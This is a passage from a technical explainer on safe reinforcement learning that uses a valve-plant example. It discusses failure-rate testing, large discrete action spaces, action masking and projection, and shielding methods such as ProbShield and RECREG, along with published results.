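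These results are about reward, but they also apply to safe reinforcement learning, because an ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose cost limit never matters. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, make the stronger assumption that the Q-functions of every policy are linear in the features. They show that a learner with a simulator can then find a nearly optimal policy that strictly meets the limit, using an amount of data polynomial in d and 1/ε. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, prove that if the assumption holds only for a chosen set of policies, the computation can be intractable for two common kinds of policy, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

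### Comparing predictions with outcomes

An engineer can detect some of these errors by freezing the policy, running it and comparing the predicted cost with the measured cost. If the critic predicts an average of 3 over-pressure steps and the plant averages 5, the critic is underestimating the cost. A prediction below 0, or above the largest possible total, suggests that the estimates may be diverging.

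A critic can also warn of failure during an episode. In one trial by Jang and colleagues, the critic's safety rating fell when the robot gripped the bowl poorly, before any almonds spilled. But a critic may not warn of a danger that is missing from its data, so the operator also has to test how often the policy fails.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose the policy completes n independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

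p = 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most one episode in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure. At 100 steps per episode and one step per second, that is nine and a half years of continuous operation. If one of the n episodes fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Published tests are much smaller. Jang and colleagues ran 20 trials for each setting, and even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Li and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes, which could show at best that the rate is below 0.15%.

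The rule also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose 100 candidate policies each fail in 1% of episodes, and the engineer tests each one for 300 episodes. By chance, about five will have no failures. Choosing one of them and quoting 3/300 would repeat the agent's mistake of picking the lowest estimate, so the chosen policy needs a new test.

### What average cost hides

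A limit on average cost still allows a few disastrous episodes, and a short test may miss them. Suppose one policy has one over-pressure step in every tenth episode, and another has 100 in one episode out of 1,000. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per episode. In a test of 100 episodes, however, the second policy has a 90% chance of having no violations, so it will usually look safer.

Methods with similar average costs can differ in their share of episodes without any violation, which Wagner and colleagues call the safety probability. In a task where a simulated swimming robot has to obey a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian and a similar method, TRPO-Lagrangian, had average costs of 6.5 and 6.3 but safety probabilities of 57% and 33%, although both probabilities varied widely between training runs.

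Average cost and safety probability can rank methods in opposite orders. On the same task, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 and a safety probability of 98%, while another method, CUP, had 0.14 and 90%. SB-TRPO had fewer unsafe episodes, but its unsafe episodes were much worse on average. SB-TRPO's record is better if any violation could burst a pipe, while CUP's is better if the harm grows with each unsafe step.

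Safety probability does not measure whether the agent completes its task. A policy that keeps all the valves closed would score 100%. Li and colleagues found a less extreme case in their overtaking task, where two methods had 97 and 99 collisions in 2,000 episodes, but the first method also ran out of time in 887 episodes while the second never did.

Safe reward, which counts an unsafe episode's reward as zero, also reflects how well the agent does its job. A policy that earns 100 per episode but is unsafe in 10% of episodes has a safe reward of 90, while a policy that earns 60 and is always safe has a safe reward of 60. The first policy scores higher because the measure treats an unsafe episode as no worse than one that earns nothing. When rewards are negative, a violation can even improve the score. On the robot navigation task described earlier, PPO with PID updates had an average reward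 of −2.3 but a safe reward of −1.8. Safe reward is therefore useful only alongside the safety probability.

### Testing on conditions the agent has not seen

Even three million clean episodes show only that the policy is safe under the conditions of the test. If every episode starts with all valves closed, the test may never show what happens when an operator hands over the plant with 11 valves open. If valves stick 2% of the time in the simulator and 5% of the time in the plant, the policy may not be safe there.

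An engineer can check for this by holding back some environments, such as ones with different starting settings, sticking rates or pipe layouts. Nobody should use these to train the agent, adjust the training settings or choose between policies, because the policy could then be fitted to them too.

The number of held-out environments matters as well as the number of episodes. Suppose a policy completes 10,000 clean episodes in each of 20 simulated plants, chosen at random from those where it might be used. Episodes in the same plant share its peculiarities, so the 200,000 episodes are not independent evidence about a new plant. With 20 plants, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 14%, so the policy could still be unsafe in up to that share of the others.

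## How can an agent choose safely among thousands or millions of actions?

Even with a perfect critic, an agent in the large version of the valve plant has to find the best of 1,048,576 valve settings at every step. Several shortcuts examine only a few actions, but some handle dangerous combinations of valves badly. Engineers therefore often add a rule that excludes unsafe actions whatever the critic predicts. In this section, a violation is an unsafe event, such as a burst pipe.

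### The cost of scoring every action

The small network described earlier takes the present and proposed valve settings and returns one value. Each evaluation takes 2,624 multiplications, so comparing all the settings takes about 2.8 billion. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion multiplications a second can do this in less than a millisecond. Training takes far longer, because Q-learning has to find the best next action for every recorded step it learns from. A million updates, each using 256 recorded steps, would take that processor about 20 hours. With 30 valves, the same training would take more than three years.

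The network could instead have one output per action, but its last layer would then need 68 million parameters for 20 valves. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* reports this problem in Atari games, where an agent chose a sequence of several joystick moves at once. With 18 possible moves, a sequence of four needs 104,976 outputs and a sequence of eight needs 11 billion. The network for sequences of eight could not fit into a reasonable amount of memory.

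Having a separate output for every action also makes learning harder. *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of policy in a ten-dimensional maze where the agent sets 20 movement switches at once, which gives it as many actions as the large valve plant. Some combinations of switches lead into pits, which end the episode with a large penalty. A policy with a separate output for every combination averaged −801, while the best policy scored −12.

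### Choosing part by part

A factored policy chooses each valve's position independently:

π(a | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) × π_2(a_2 | s) × … × π_20(a_20 | s).

One run of the network gives 20 probabilities, and the agent draws each valve's position separately. This takes little computation, but it can be unsafe when valves interact. For example, valves 3 and 4 might each be safe to open alone but burst a pipe if both are open. If the policy opens each with probability one half, it opens both in a quarter of its decisions. To rule this out, it has to keep at least one of them closed in every state. It can open valve 3 in some states and valve 4 in others, but it can't choose at random between them in the same state. Landers and colleagues give the real example of drugs that may be safe individually but harmful in combination.

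A factored critic has a similar weakness. It adds up a separate contribution from each valve, so its predictions for valves 3 and 4 must satisfy

C(both open) = C(only 3 open) + C(only 4 open) − C(both closed).

If the training data contain only the three safe cases, all with zero cost, the critic predicts zero cost for opening both valves. Adding accidents to the data would raise that prediction, but the critic still could not fit all four cases exactly. If the four cases are equally common and the accident has a cost of 10, the best fit predicts 7.5 for the accident and 2.5 for opening either valve alone, even though opening just one is safe.

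An autoregressive policy sets the valves one at a time, taking earlier choices into account. For example, it can open valve 3 half the time and open valve 4 only when valve 3 is closed. This takes 20 short steps instead of a million evaluations. The agent can also apply a safety rule at each step. If each open valve adds one unit of pressure and the limit is 12, the agent can keep a running total and leave every remaining valve closed once the total reaches 12. This replaces a list of 137,980 forbidden settings with 20 checks. If the plant also needed at least ten open valves, the rule would have to account for the valves not yet set, because after closing ten valves the agent would have to open all the others.

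An autoregressive policy can in principle represent any distribution over valve settings, whichever order it uses, but the order can affect learning. In the maze, the autoregressive policy scored −28.6 and the factored one −50.9. SAINT scored best, at −12.2. It uses attention to combine information about all the parts before choosing each part's position.

Landers and colleagues write that SAINT can use separate distributions for the parts of an action without losing modelling capacity. That is true for a policy that picks one fixed action in each state. But SAINT still draws the parts independently given the state, so a random choice between valves 3 and 4 would have the same problem as before. This matters for a CMDP because its best policy may have to be random.

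A critic can also search for a good combination without scoring every one. *BraVE* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) arranges the actions in a tree, and the number of complete actions it scores grows only linearly with the number of parts in an action. It learns from a fixed dataset and outperformed earlier methods by up to 20 times in environments with more than four million actions.

### Searching near a proposed action

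The Wolpertinger method, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2015), treats each action as a point in space. The policy network outputs a point, which may not match a real action. The agent then finds the k real actions nearest to it and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

For the valve plant, the proposal could be 20 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each valve. Rounding each number gives the nearest setting, and then flipping the valve whose number is closest to one half gives the second nearest. With k = 100, the agent runs the policy network once and uses the critic to evaluate the 100 nearest settings.

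This works well only if nearby actions have similar effects. A setting with 12 open valves can differ from one with 13 by a single valve, yet only the first is safe. As *Breaking the Grid* (2026) notes, the critic scores the candidates only after the search has chosen them, so it can't direct the search towards better actions elsewhere. In the maze with a million actions, Wolpertinger scored −675, not much better than the policy with a separate output for every combination.

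### Solving an optimisation problem at each step

If the Q-function is a weighted sum of the valve settings, choosing an action is a small optimisation problem:

maximise w_1 x_1 + … + w_20 x_20

subject to p_1 x_1 + … + p_20 x_20 ≤ 12 and x_3 + x_4 ≤ 1,

where x_i is 1 if valve i is open and p_i is the pressure it adds. The second constraint stops valves 3 and 4 from opening together. When the pressures are whole numbers, a standard method can solve this in a few hundred operations.

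A neural critic makes the problem harder. If it has 64 hidden units that each output either zero or a weighted sum, the solver needs 64 more on/off variables, for a total of 84. Solvers can often handle problems of this size, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. An exact solver also tends to pick settings that the critic overrates, and the constraints limit the harm only if they cover every hazard.

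### Discrete diffusion policies

A discrete diffusion policy begins with every valve marked "unknown". At each step the network predicts positions for all the unknown valves, and the policy fixes some of those positions. Later predictions take the fixed positions into account. With five steps, the policy fixes about four valves at a time and runs the network five times instead of a million.

To improve such a policy, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* draws a batch of actions from the old policy and weights each in proportion to exp(A/τ), where A is the action's advantage and τ controls how strongly training favours good actions. For example, if two actions have advantages of 2 and 0 and τ = 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network then learns to reconstruct the sampled actions, with more emphasis on those with larger weights.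 A second version adjusts the policy directly, using limited updates like those of PPO.

On Atari, the first version outperformed strong baselines in 36 of 56 games. In simulated football with 11 players a side, the second version won 99.4% of matches, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method and 33.1% for a plain autoregressive policy. But with a tenth of the training data, the second version won no matches, while the first won 68.5%.

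These experiments measured reward or wins and set no safety limit. The method also chooses independently among valves that it fixes in the same step. Suppose it should open either valve 3 or valve 4, with equal probability, and is equally likely to fix each valve at any of five steps. It fixes both in the same step 20% of the time and opens both in a quarter of those cases, so it bursts the pipe in 5% of its decisions. With 20 steps, it still does so in 1.25% of them.

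The table compares these approaches for the large valve plant.

| Method | Computation per decision | What prevents valves 3 and 4 from opening together |
|---|---|---|
| Score every action | 1,048,576 critic evaluations | An accurate critic |
| Factored policy | 1 network run | Always keeping one of them closed |
| Autoregressive policy | 20 short steps | Making the later choice depend on the earlier one |
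| Wolpertinger, k = 100 | 1 network run and 100 critic evaluations | An accurate critic |
| Optimisation | A problem with 20 to 84 on/off variables | An explicit constraint |
| Diffusion, 5 steps | 5 network runs | Fixing them in different steps |

### Masking unsafe actions before the choice

A policy network usually gives each action a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. An action mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, which makes that action's probability practically zero.

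Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how this changes learning. Suppose that four actions have equal scores, and the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

If a mask forbids the third action, the gradient becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

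Once a forbidden action is masked, its score has no effect on the update. Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't bias learning.

The paper also compares masking with penalties in a small strategy game where a worker harvests resources. The agent must select one of its own units before giving an order, and a random selection is less likely to be valid on larger maps. The table shows each method's average return, using the best of four penalty sizes for each map.

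| Map | Chance that a random selection is valid | Best result with a penalty | With a mask | Trained with a mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the agent trained with the largest penalty avoided invalid selections but harvested nothing. The mask covered only the selection of units and targets, so the agent could still give an invalid order. A separate mask for each valve would be similarly incomplete, because it would allow valves 3 and 4 individually without forbidding the combination.

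### Why penalties can suppress a useful action

Function approximation helps explain why penalties work so badly. Suppose valve 20 is a relief valve that is useful to open only when the pressure is dangerously high. The agent spends most of its time at normal pressure, where opening the valve brings a penalty. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to open the valve at normal pressure and, because the states share parameters, at high pressure too.

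Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the action's probability in a state the agent has not yet visited is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the effect of past updates on that state. With 21 actions and K = 5, the probability falls from 4.8% to at most 0.03%. The agent would then need over 3,000 visits to the high-pressure state, on average, to try the relief valve once. The proof assumes fixed features that overlap between states, and that an invalid action is always worse than the best valid one.

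In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the action for descending a staircase is valid only when the agent is on one. Without a mask to block invalid actions, the probability that the agent descended when it was on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. The agent eventually recovered much of its lost performance, and with the largest network its final return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. An agent controlling a real plant might not have enough time to recover.

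Training with a mask has a different drawback. The agent may never learn which actions are valid, because the mask already excludes the invalid ones. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the return fell to −0.9. They therefore trained part of the network to predict the mask. The agent had a return of 43.2 when it used these predictions instead of the true mask.

The predictions were 99% accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure of how well they handle rare actions. If the relief valve is useful in only 1% of states, a predictor that always forbids it is also 99% accurate. The earlier guarantee of at most one mistake per feature doesn't apply here, because it requires a linear safety score that the agent can observe exactly.

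A learned mask can also be stricter than training that limits average cost. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the risk of each simulated mission plan, and allowed the policy to choose only plans with low enough predicted risk. The target was a violation rate of at most 5% in each of five scenarios. Ordinary PPO broke a limit in 44% of test missions. One method that limited the average stayed within its overall limit, but its violation rate in one scenario was almost four times the permitted rate. The policy restricted by the risk model stayed within 5% in every scenario, and 4% of its training missions had a violation. Cancelling the mission was always allowed and counted as safe.

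### Moving an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one

Projection lets the policy propose any action and then executes the closest safe one:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to a′ being safe.

Projection works most naturally with continuous actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a suitable distance may not exist for discrete actions. In the valve plant, an engineer could measure distance by counting the valves that differ, but many actions may tie. If the agent proposes opening 14 valves and the limit is 12, there are 91 ways to leave two of them closed, all equally close to the proposal. The projection needs another rule, such as the critic's prediction, to choose between them.

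Projection also hides information from the agent. Suppose a valve can open partway and the safe limit is 60%. Proposals of 70% and 100% both become 60% and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 70% was closer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It does more harm when training calculates gradients through the projection, because changing the proposal from 100% to 99% has no effect on the executed action. When training treats the projection as part of the environment, the critic can partly compensate. A penalty proportional to the correction helps, because it penalizes 100% more than 70%.

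The critic's targets should exclude unsafe actions too. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, analyse the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over safe actions a′.

Suppose the reward is 2, γ = 0.9, the best safe action in the next state has a Q-value of 20, and the critic wrongly gives an unsafe action a value of 50. The ordinary target uses the maximum over all actions, which gives 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47. Restricting the maximum to safe actions gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. Without this restriction, an action the agent can never take could inflate its value estimates.

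Masking and projection can prevent unsafe actions during training if the safety rule is correct. A penalty alone is applied only after the harm has occurred, but it can be useful alongside either method. In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, projection, and replacement of an unsafe action with a known safe one. All three methods kept both systems safe, and replacement performed best on average. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved performance.

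### Restricting ventilator settings to those that clinicians used

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a mask of this kind to mechanical ventilation in intensive care. The agent recommends six settings, including the breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the oxygen concentration. Clinicians divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 combinations. The mask kept only the 1,870 combinations, about 7%, that appeared in records covering 12,572 patients and 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

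Limiting the agent to combinations that appear in the records protects against untried combinations whose values the critic overestimates. The critic adds up a separate contribution from each setting, so it has the same weakness as the factored valve critic. For example, low breath volume may be acceptable with plenty of oxygen, and low oxygen may be acceptable with large breaths. The critic could then give a good rating to low breath volume with low oxygen, which can starve the patient of oxygen. If that combination never appears in the records, the agent can't choose it.

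The restriction relies on clinicians having used only safe combinations, but they may have made mistakes. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still recommend unsafe settings that appear in the records. The list is also the same for every patient, so it allows settings that were right for one patient even when they would harm another. And it excludes any good combination that clinicians never tried.

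The restricted policy had an estimated value of −5.42, compared with −8.83 for the clinicians' decisions. However, its choices were often unlike clinicians' choices for similar patients. On a log-likelihood measure of similarity, where higher is closer, it scored −28.5, while a policy that chose exact values for the continuous settings scored −0.4. Part of this difference may come from converting ranges back into exact settings. When the researchers grouped the exact-value policy's choices into ranges and used the most common value in each range, its score fell to −36.0.

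The benefit was estimated from past records, so it may be too optimistic. The researchers did not test the policies on patients, and they call for clinical trials.

### Results on industrial planning problems

Industrial planning often combines on/off choices with limits that link decisions over time. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine test environments of this kind and compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They counted a problem as solved reasonably well if an algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its cost below 25.

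At least one algorithm met this standard in inventory management, maintenance scheduling, grid storage and switching five power generators on and off over 24 hours. None met it in a blending problem or in two chemical production scheduling problems. The production problems were small, with three tasks, three pieces of equipment and 30 time periods. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that a slight change to an action can suddenly make a schedule infeasible, and that the resulting cost may appear only later. Both effects make gradient-based learning unstable.

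The most successful algorithm overall was a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a trust-region method. It kept its cost within the limit in five environments and also met the reward standard in three. None of the eight algorithms used a learned mask or an autoregressive policy, so the results don't show whether those would have helped. In several environments, the simulator corrected infeasible actions and added a cost for the correction.

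Ramanujam and colleagues also used a conventional optimisation solver to find the best possible rewards. The solver could find the optimum for the problems without randomness while strictly enforcing every constraint. It needed a complete mathematical model of each problem, which the learning algorithms did not have.

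## How can unsafe actions be blocked when the states cannot be enumerated?

Some actions are unsafe in themselves, such as opening one valve too many, and an engineer can forbid them with a simple rule. Others look harmless but leave the agent with no safe action several steps later. To prevent this, a shield calculates the risk of later harm and replaces actions that are too risky. The classical method calculates this risk for every action in every state, which isn't feasible for a large problem. Researchers have built shields that calculate risk only a few steps ahead, simulate the future in a learned model, or learn to estimate risk from experience. These shields can work in larger problems, but their guarantees are weaker.

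In this section, a violation is any breach of the safety rule.

### A classical shield, step by step

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a program that builds shields. The engineer first gives it a model of everything that matters for safety. For the valve plant, the model includes the valve positions and the 2% chance that a valve sticks, but not the amount of product delivered.

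The engineer also supplies a safety rule. Suppose the pipe can withstand more than 10 units of pressure for three steps in a row but bursts on the fourth. A list of open valves doesn't show how long the pressure has been high. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such rules in *RECREG* with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The automaton for this rule has four states for 0, 1, 2 or 3 high-pressure steps in a row, and a fifth for a burst pipe.

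Combining the model with the automaton gives a larger MDP, called the product. Each of its states is a valve setting together with an automaton state, so it includes all the history that the rule needs. The shield then calculates the risk of each action in each of these states:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′.

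Suppose each open valve adds one unit of pressure, 11 valves are open, and the pressure has been high for one step. The agent has three kinds of action:

| Action | What would burst the pipe | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close a valve | Valves stick three times in a row | 0.0008% |
| Do nothing | Valves stick twice in a row on later steps | 0.04% |
| Open another valve | Either of the two closures now needed fails | 3.9% |

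With a threshold of 1%, the shield blocks the third action, either by masking it before the agent chooses or by replacing it afterwards. If every action exceeds the threshold, TempestPy allows only the least risky ones.

The calculated risks are correct if the model is correct. An engineer who doesn't know how some part of the environment behaves can model it as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The guarantee then holds however that part behaves, although the shield may block more actions.

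### Why the product becomes too large

The product has 5.2 million states for the small plant, and the shield has to calculate 110 million risks. That number rises to 166 billion with 30 valves, and to 5.5 trillion in the large version of the 20-valve plant. A second safety rule with its own five-state automaton could multiply these numbers by five again. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that TempestPy lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces.

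Value iteration, a common way to calculate risk, can dangerously underestimate it if stopped early. It starts by assuming zero risk everywhere except in states that already break the rule, then repeatedly updates each state's risk from the states that can follow it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that this gives only a lower bound on the risk, and uses a variant that also calculates an upper bound so that its shield never underestimates the risk.

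### Limiting the risk of a whole episode

A shield with a fixed threshold can still allow a high total risk. If the agent repeatedly takes actions with a 1% chance of an immediate violation, each one passes a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%.

ProbShield (Hamel-De le Court et al.) avoids this by adding a safety level to the state, defined as the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from its state.

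For example, suppose the current level is 5%, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. From A the agent can avoid all risk, but from B the lowest possible risk is 20%. The agent could choose levels of 3% for A and 23% for B, because 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. It would then have some freedom to take risks in either state.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules stays within the overall limit, including during training. If the calculated minimum risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best safe policy for the original problem. Both results require the engineer to know the transition probabilities that affect safety.

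Leaving out details that don't affect safety makes larger problems feasible. In a Pacman game, the risk calculation ignored the coins because they don't affect whether a ghost catches the agent. The simplified model still had more than 100,000 states. ProbShield also makes the agent's choices more complicated, because each action needs a safety level for every possible outcome. An action in the small valve plant has at most two outcomes, but an action that switches 12 valves in the large version has 4,096, because each valve may move or stick.

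### Looking only a few steps ahead

Online shielding calculates risks while the agent is running, and only for states it could reach soon. In the small valve plant, the agent can reach at most 1,351 valve settings within three steps. With 40 valves, it can reach 10,701 of about a trillion settings in the same number of steps. The method doesn't reduce the number of settings to check in the large version of the plant, because the agent can reach every setting in a single step.

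*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake is in a corridor, the shield works out where both snakes could be within a few steps of the next crossing. For each direction, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision. It can repeat the calculation when the other snake chooses a corridor, since this removes some uncertainty.

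The online shield took less than a second to look 17 steps ahead in all 200 measurements. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and horizons close to 30 steps took more than 10 seconds on average. An earlier shield that calculated every risk in advance took about six hours for a horizon of 10 on a map of similar size. The online shield avoids most of that work, but its computing time still grows exponentially with the horizon.

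The guarantee covers only those few steps. Within them, the calculated probability is correct if the model of the game and the other player is correct and the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The agent may still enter a situation where a collision becomes unavoidable just after those steps. The calculation also has no fixed maximum duration, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait for it to finish.

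### Simulating the future in a learned model

Online shielding still needs someone to write the model. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) learn the model from experience instead. Their shield for Atari games uses DreamerV2, a system that compresses screen images into a short internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. An expert still has to label which game states are unsafe.

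Before the agent acts, the shield simulates many possible futures in the learned model and counts how many contain a violation. If the proportion is too high, a backup policy trained to minimise cost chooses the action instead. A critic estimates the cost beyond the end of each simulation. In the paper's example, a robot can step onto a conveyor belt that ends in acid. A two-step simulation may stop before the robot reaches the acid, but the critic can learn that stepping onto the belt is dangerous.

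Estimating the probability of a violation to within an error e, with confidence 1 − δ, takes

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

simulated runs, or 738 for an error of five percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee assumes that the simulations use the true transition probabilities. It covers the error from running too few simulations, but not errors in the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a valve never sticks, a million simulated runs will still miss that danger.

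In preliminary tests on a small set of Atari games, this shield reduced violations, and in some games the agent also learned faster.

### RECREG's backup policy and risk budget

*RECREG* combines several of these ideas. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and a shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

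*RECREG* estimates risk based on what the backup policy would do, so its shield is less restrictive than that of Recovery RL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of continuing with the combined task and backup policies. If the task policy is likely to open too many valves later, Recovery RL may block an action that is safe now, even though the backup policy could still take over.

RECREG doesn't discount the steps before a violation when it trains the backup policy, so early and late violations count equally. Minimising the expected cost therefore also minimises the probability that a violation ever occurs. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps from now would count only 37% as much as an immediate one.

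To limit the risk of a whole episode, RECREG gives each step a risk limit ε_t, and the sum of these limits must not exceed the total allowance ε:

ε_0 + ε_1 + ε_2 + … ≤ ε.

With an allowance of 5% over 100 steps, for example, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. If the episode has no fixed end, the limits have to shrink over time. One choice is ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), which allows 3% on the first step but 0.0003% on the hundredth.

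Goodall and Belardinelli state that the probability of a violation then stays below ε for any task policy, even an untrained one. They assume that the shield estimates risk correctly and that the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. But their proof leaves out the risk from steps when the backup policy is in control. Suppose ε is 5% and the backup policy has an unavoidable 4% chance of failing on the first step. If the agent then uses the whole 5% allowance, the total risk is almost 9%. The limit holds when the backup policy has no risk at the start, as in the valve plant when all the valves begin closed.

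Equal limits can be too cautious, so RECREG can carry unused allowance forward instead. Suppose the allowance is 5%, and an action has a 1% chance of an immediate violation and a 3% chance of a later one. The shield subtracts only the 1%, which leaves slightly more than 4% if no immediate violation occurs. Subtracting all 4% would count the later risk twice, because the shield will subtract it again when the agent faces it.

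The task policy also has to learn from blocked actions. Recovery RL credits a blocked action with the result of the backup policy's replacement, so the agent may keep proposing it. RECREG instead gives the blocked action a value of zero. This works if rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes. If every safe action had a negative value, a blocked action would have the highest value.

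### RECREG's guarantees depend on what it knows

RECREG has three modes for problems small enough for a table, and a neural version for larger ones.

| Version | How it estimates risk | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known transition probabilities | Limits risk from the first training step | The transition probabilities are correct |
| Model-based | Counts observed transitions to build a model | Limits risk with high probability after enough experience | Every dangerous action reveals its risk within H* steps, and the agent has tried every state-action pair often enough |
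| Model-free | Learns the risk of each action directly | Meets the limit only as learning converges | The same horizon H*, and the agent keeps trying every pair |
| Neural | Simulates the future in a learned model | No guarantee for the trained system | Any guarantee would need a sufficiently accurate model |

All the guarantees also depend on the risk budget and on a safe enough backup policy at the start. The model-based mode requires the enormous number of visits given earlier for the valve plant. The model-free mode's convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, but the shield is supposed to stop it from trying the dangerous ones.

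RECREG can reduce the extra experience that the automaton requires. In the valve plant, how long the pressure has been high does not affect whether a valve moves or sticks, so one observed step can update the estimates for all five automaton states. Without these shared updates, the model-free mode learned slowly and had a low safety rate in a grid-world test. One part of the paper lists four states for that test's automaton, and another lists 22.

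### Results on small problems

Goodall and Belardinelli ran each method ten times on each tabular task and measured the last 100 training episodes. In one task, the agent had to cross a bridge on a 20 × 20 grid without falling into lava. Both learning modes of RECREG crossed safely in more than 99% of episodes. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO avoided the lava in 94% to 98% of episodes, but never reached the other side.

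RECREG missed its safety targets mainly in the larger state spaces. In the Pacman game described earlier, its model-free mode fell well short of the 99% target. PPO-Lagrangian was about as safe, at 89.1%, and earned more reward. CPO was safe in 97.3% of episodes and collected the food in about half of them. RECREG's model-based mode was slightly safer than CPO but rarely collected the food.

The results on a 15 × 15 grid are harder to judge because the paper gives the safety target as 99% in its results but 97.5% in its description of the task. RECREG's model-free mode was safe in about 98% of episodes under each of three safety rules, which meets only the lower figure.

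The researchers also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, giving both the true transition probabilities.

| Task | Safety target | RECREG: return | RECREG: safe episodes | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| 15 × 15 grid | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
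| Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on every task. The two results slightly below target are within the margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its more complicated action space. However, RECREG learned with a table and ProbShield with PPO's neural networks, so the learning algorithms may partly explain the difference.

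### RECREG with a neural network

The neural version of RECREG uses DreamerV3, whose internal description summarises what has happened so far. DreamerV3 can therefore learn to predict violations of rules that depend on history, and the shield doesn't need to build the product. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps, each starting with the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the estimated probability of a violation exceeds 1%, the backup policy takes over.

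This version doesn't meet the conditions of the tabular guarantee. A Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so a limit of 1% per step adds up to 270, but the guarantee requires a total below 1. The estimates are also too rough. With 512 runs, the formula above guarantees with 99% confidence only that the error is at most about seven percentage points, although the typical error is about 0.4 points when the true risk is 1%. The model-based theorem guarantees that a 30-step simulation is accurate to one percentage point only if the learned transition probabilities are off by at most about 0.03 points. The researchers did not show that DreamerV3 was this accurate.

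The method was tested on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Under the first rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must avoid being hit. Under the second, it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table shows averages over five runs, with violations counted per 10,000 steps.

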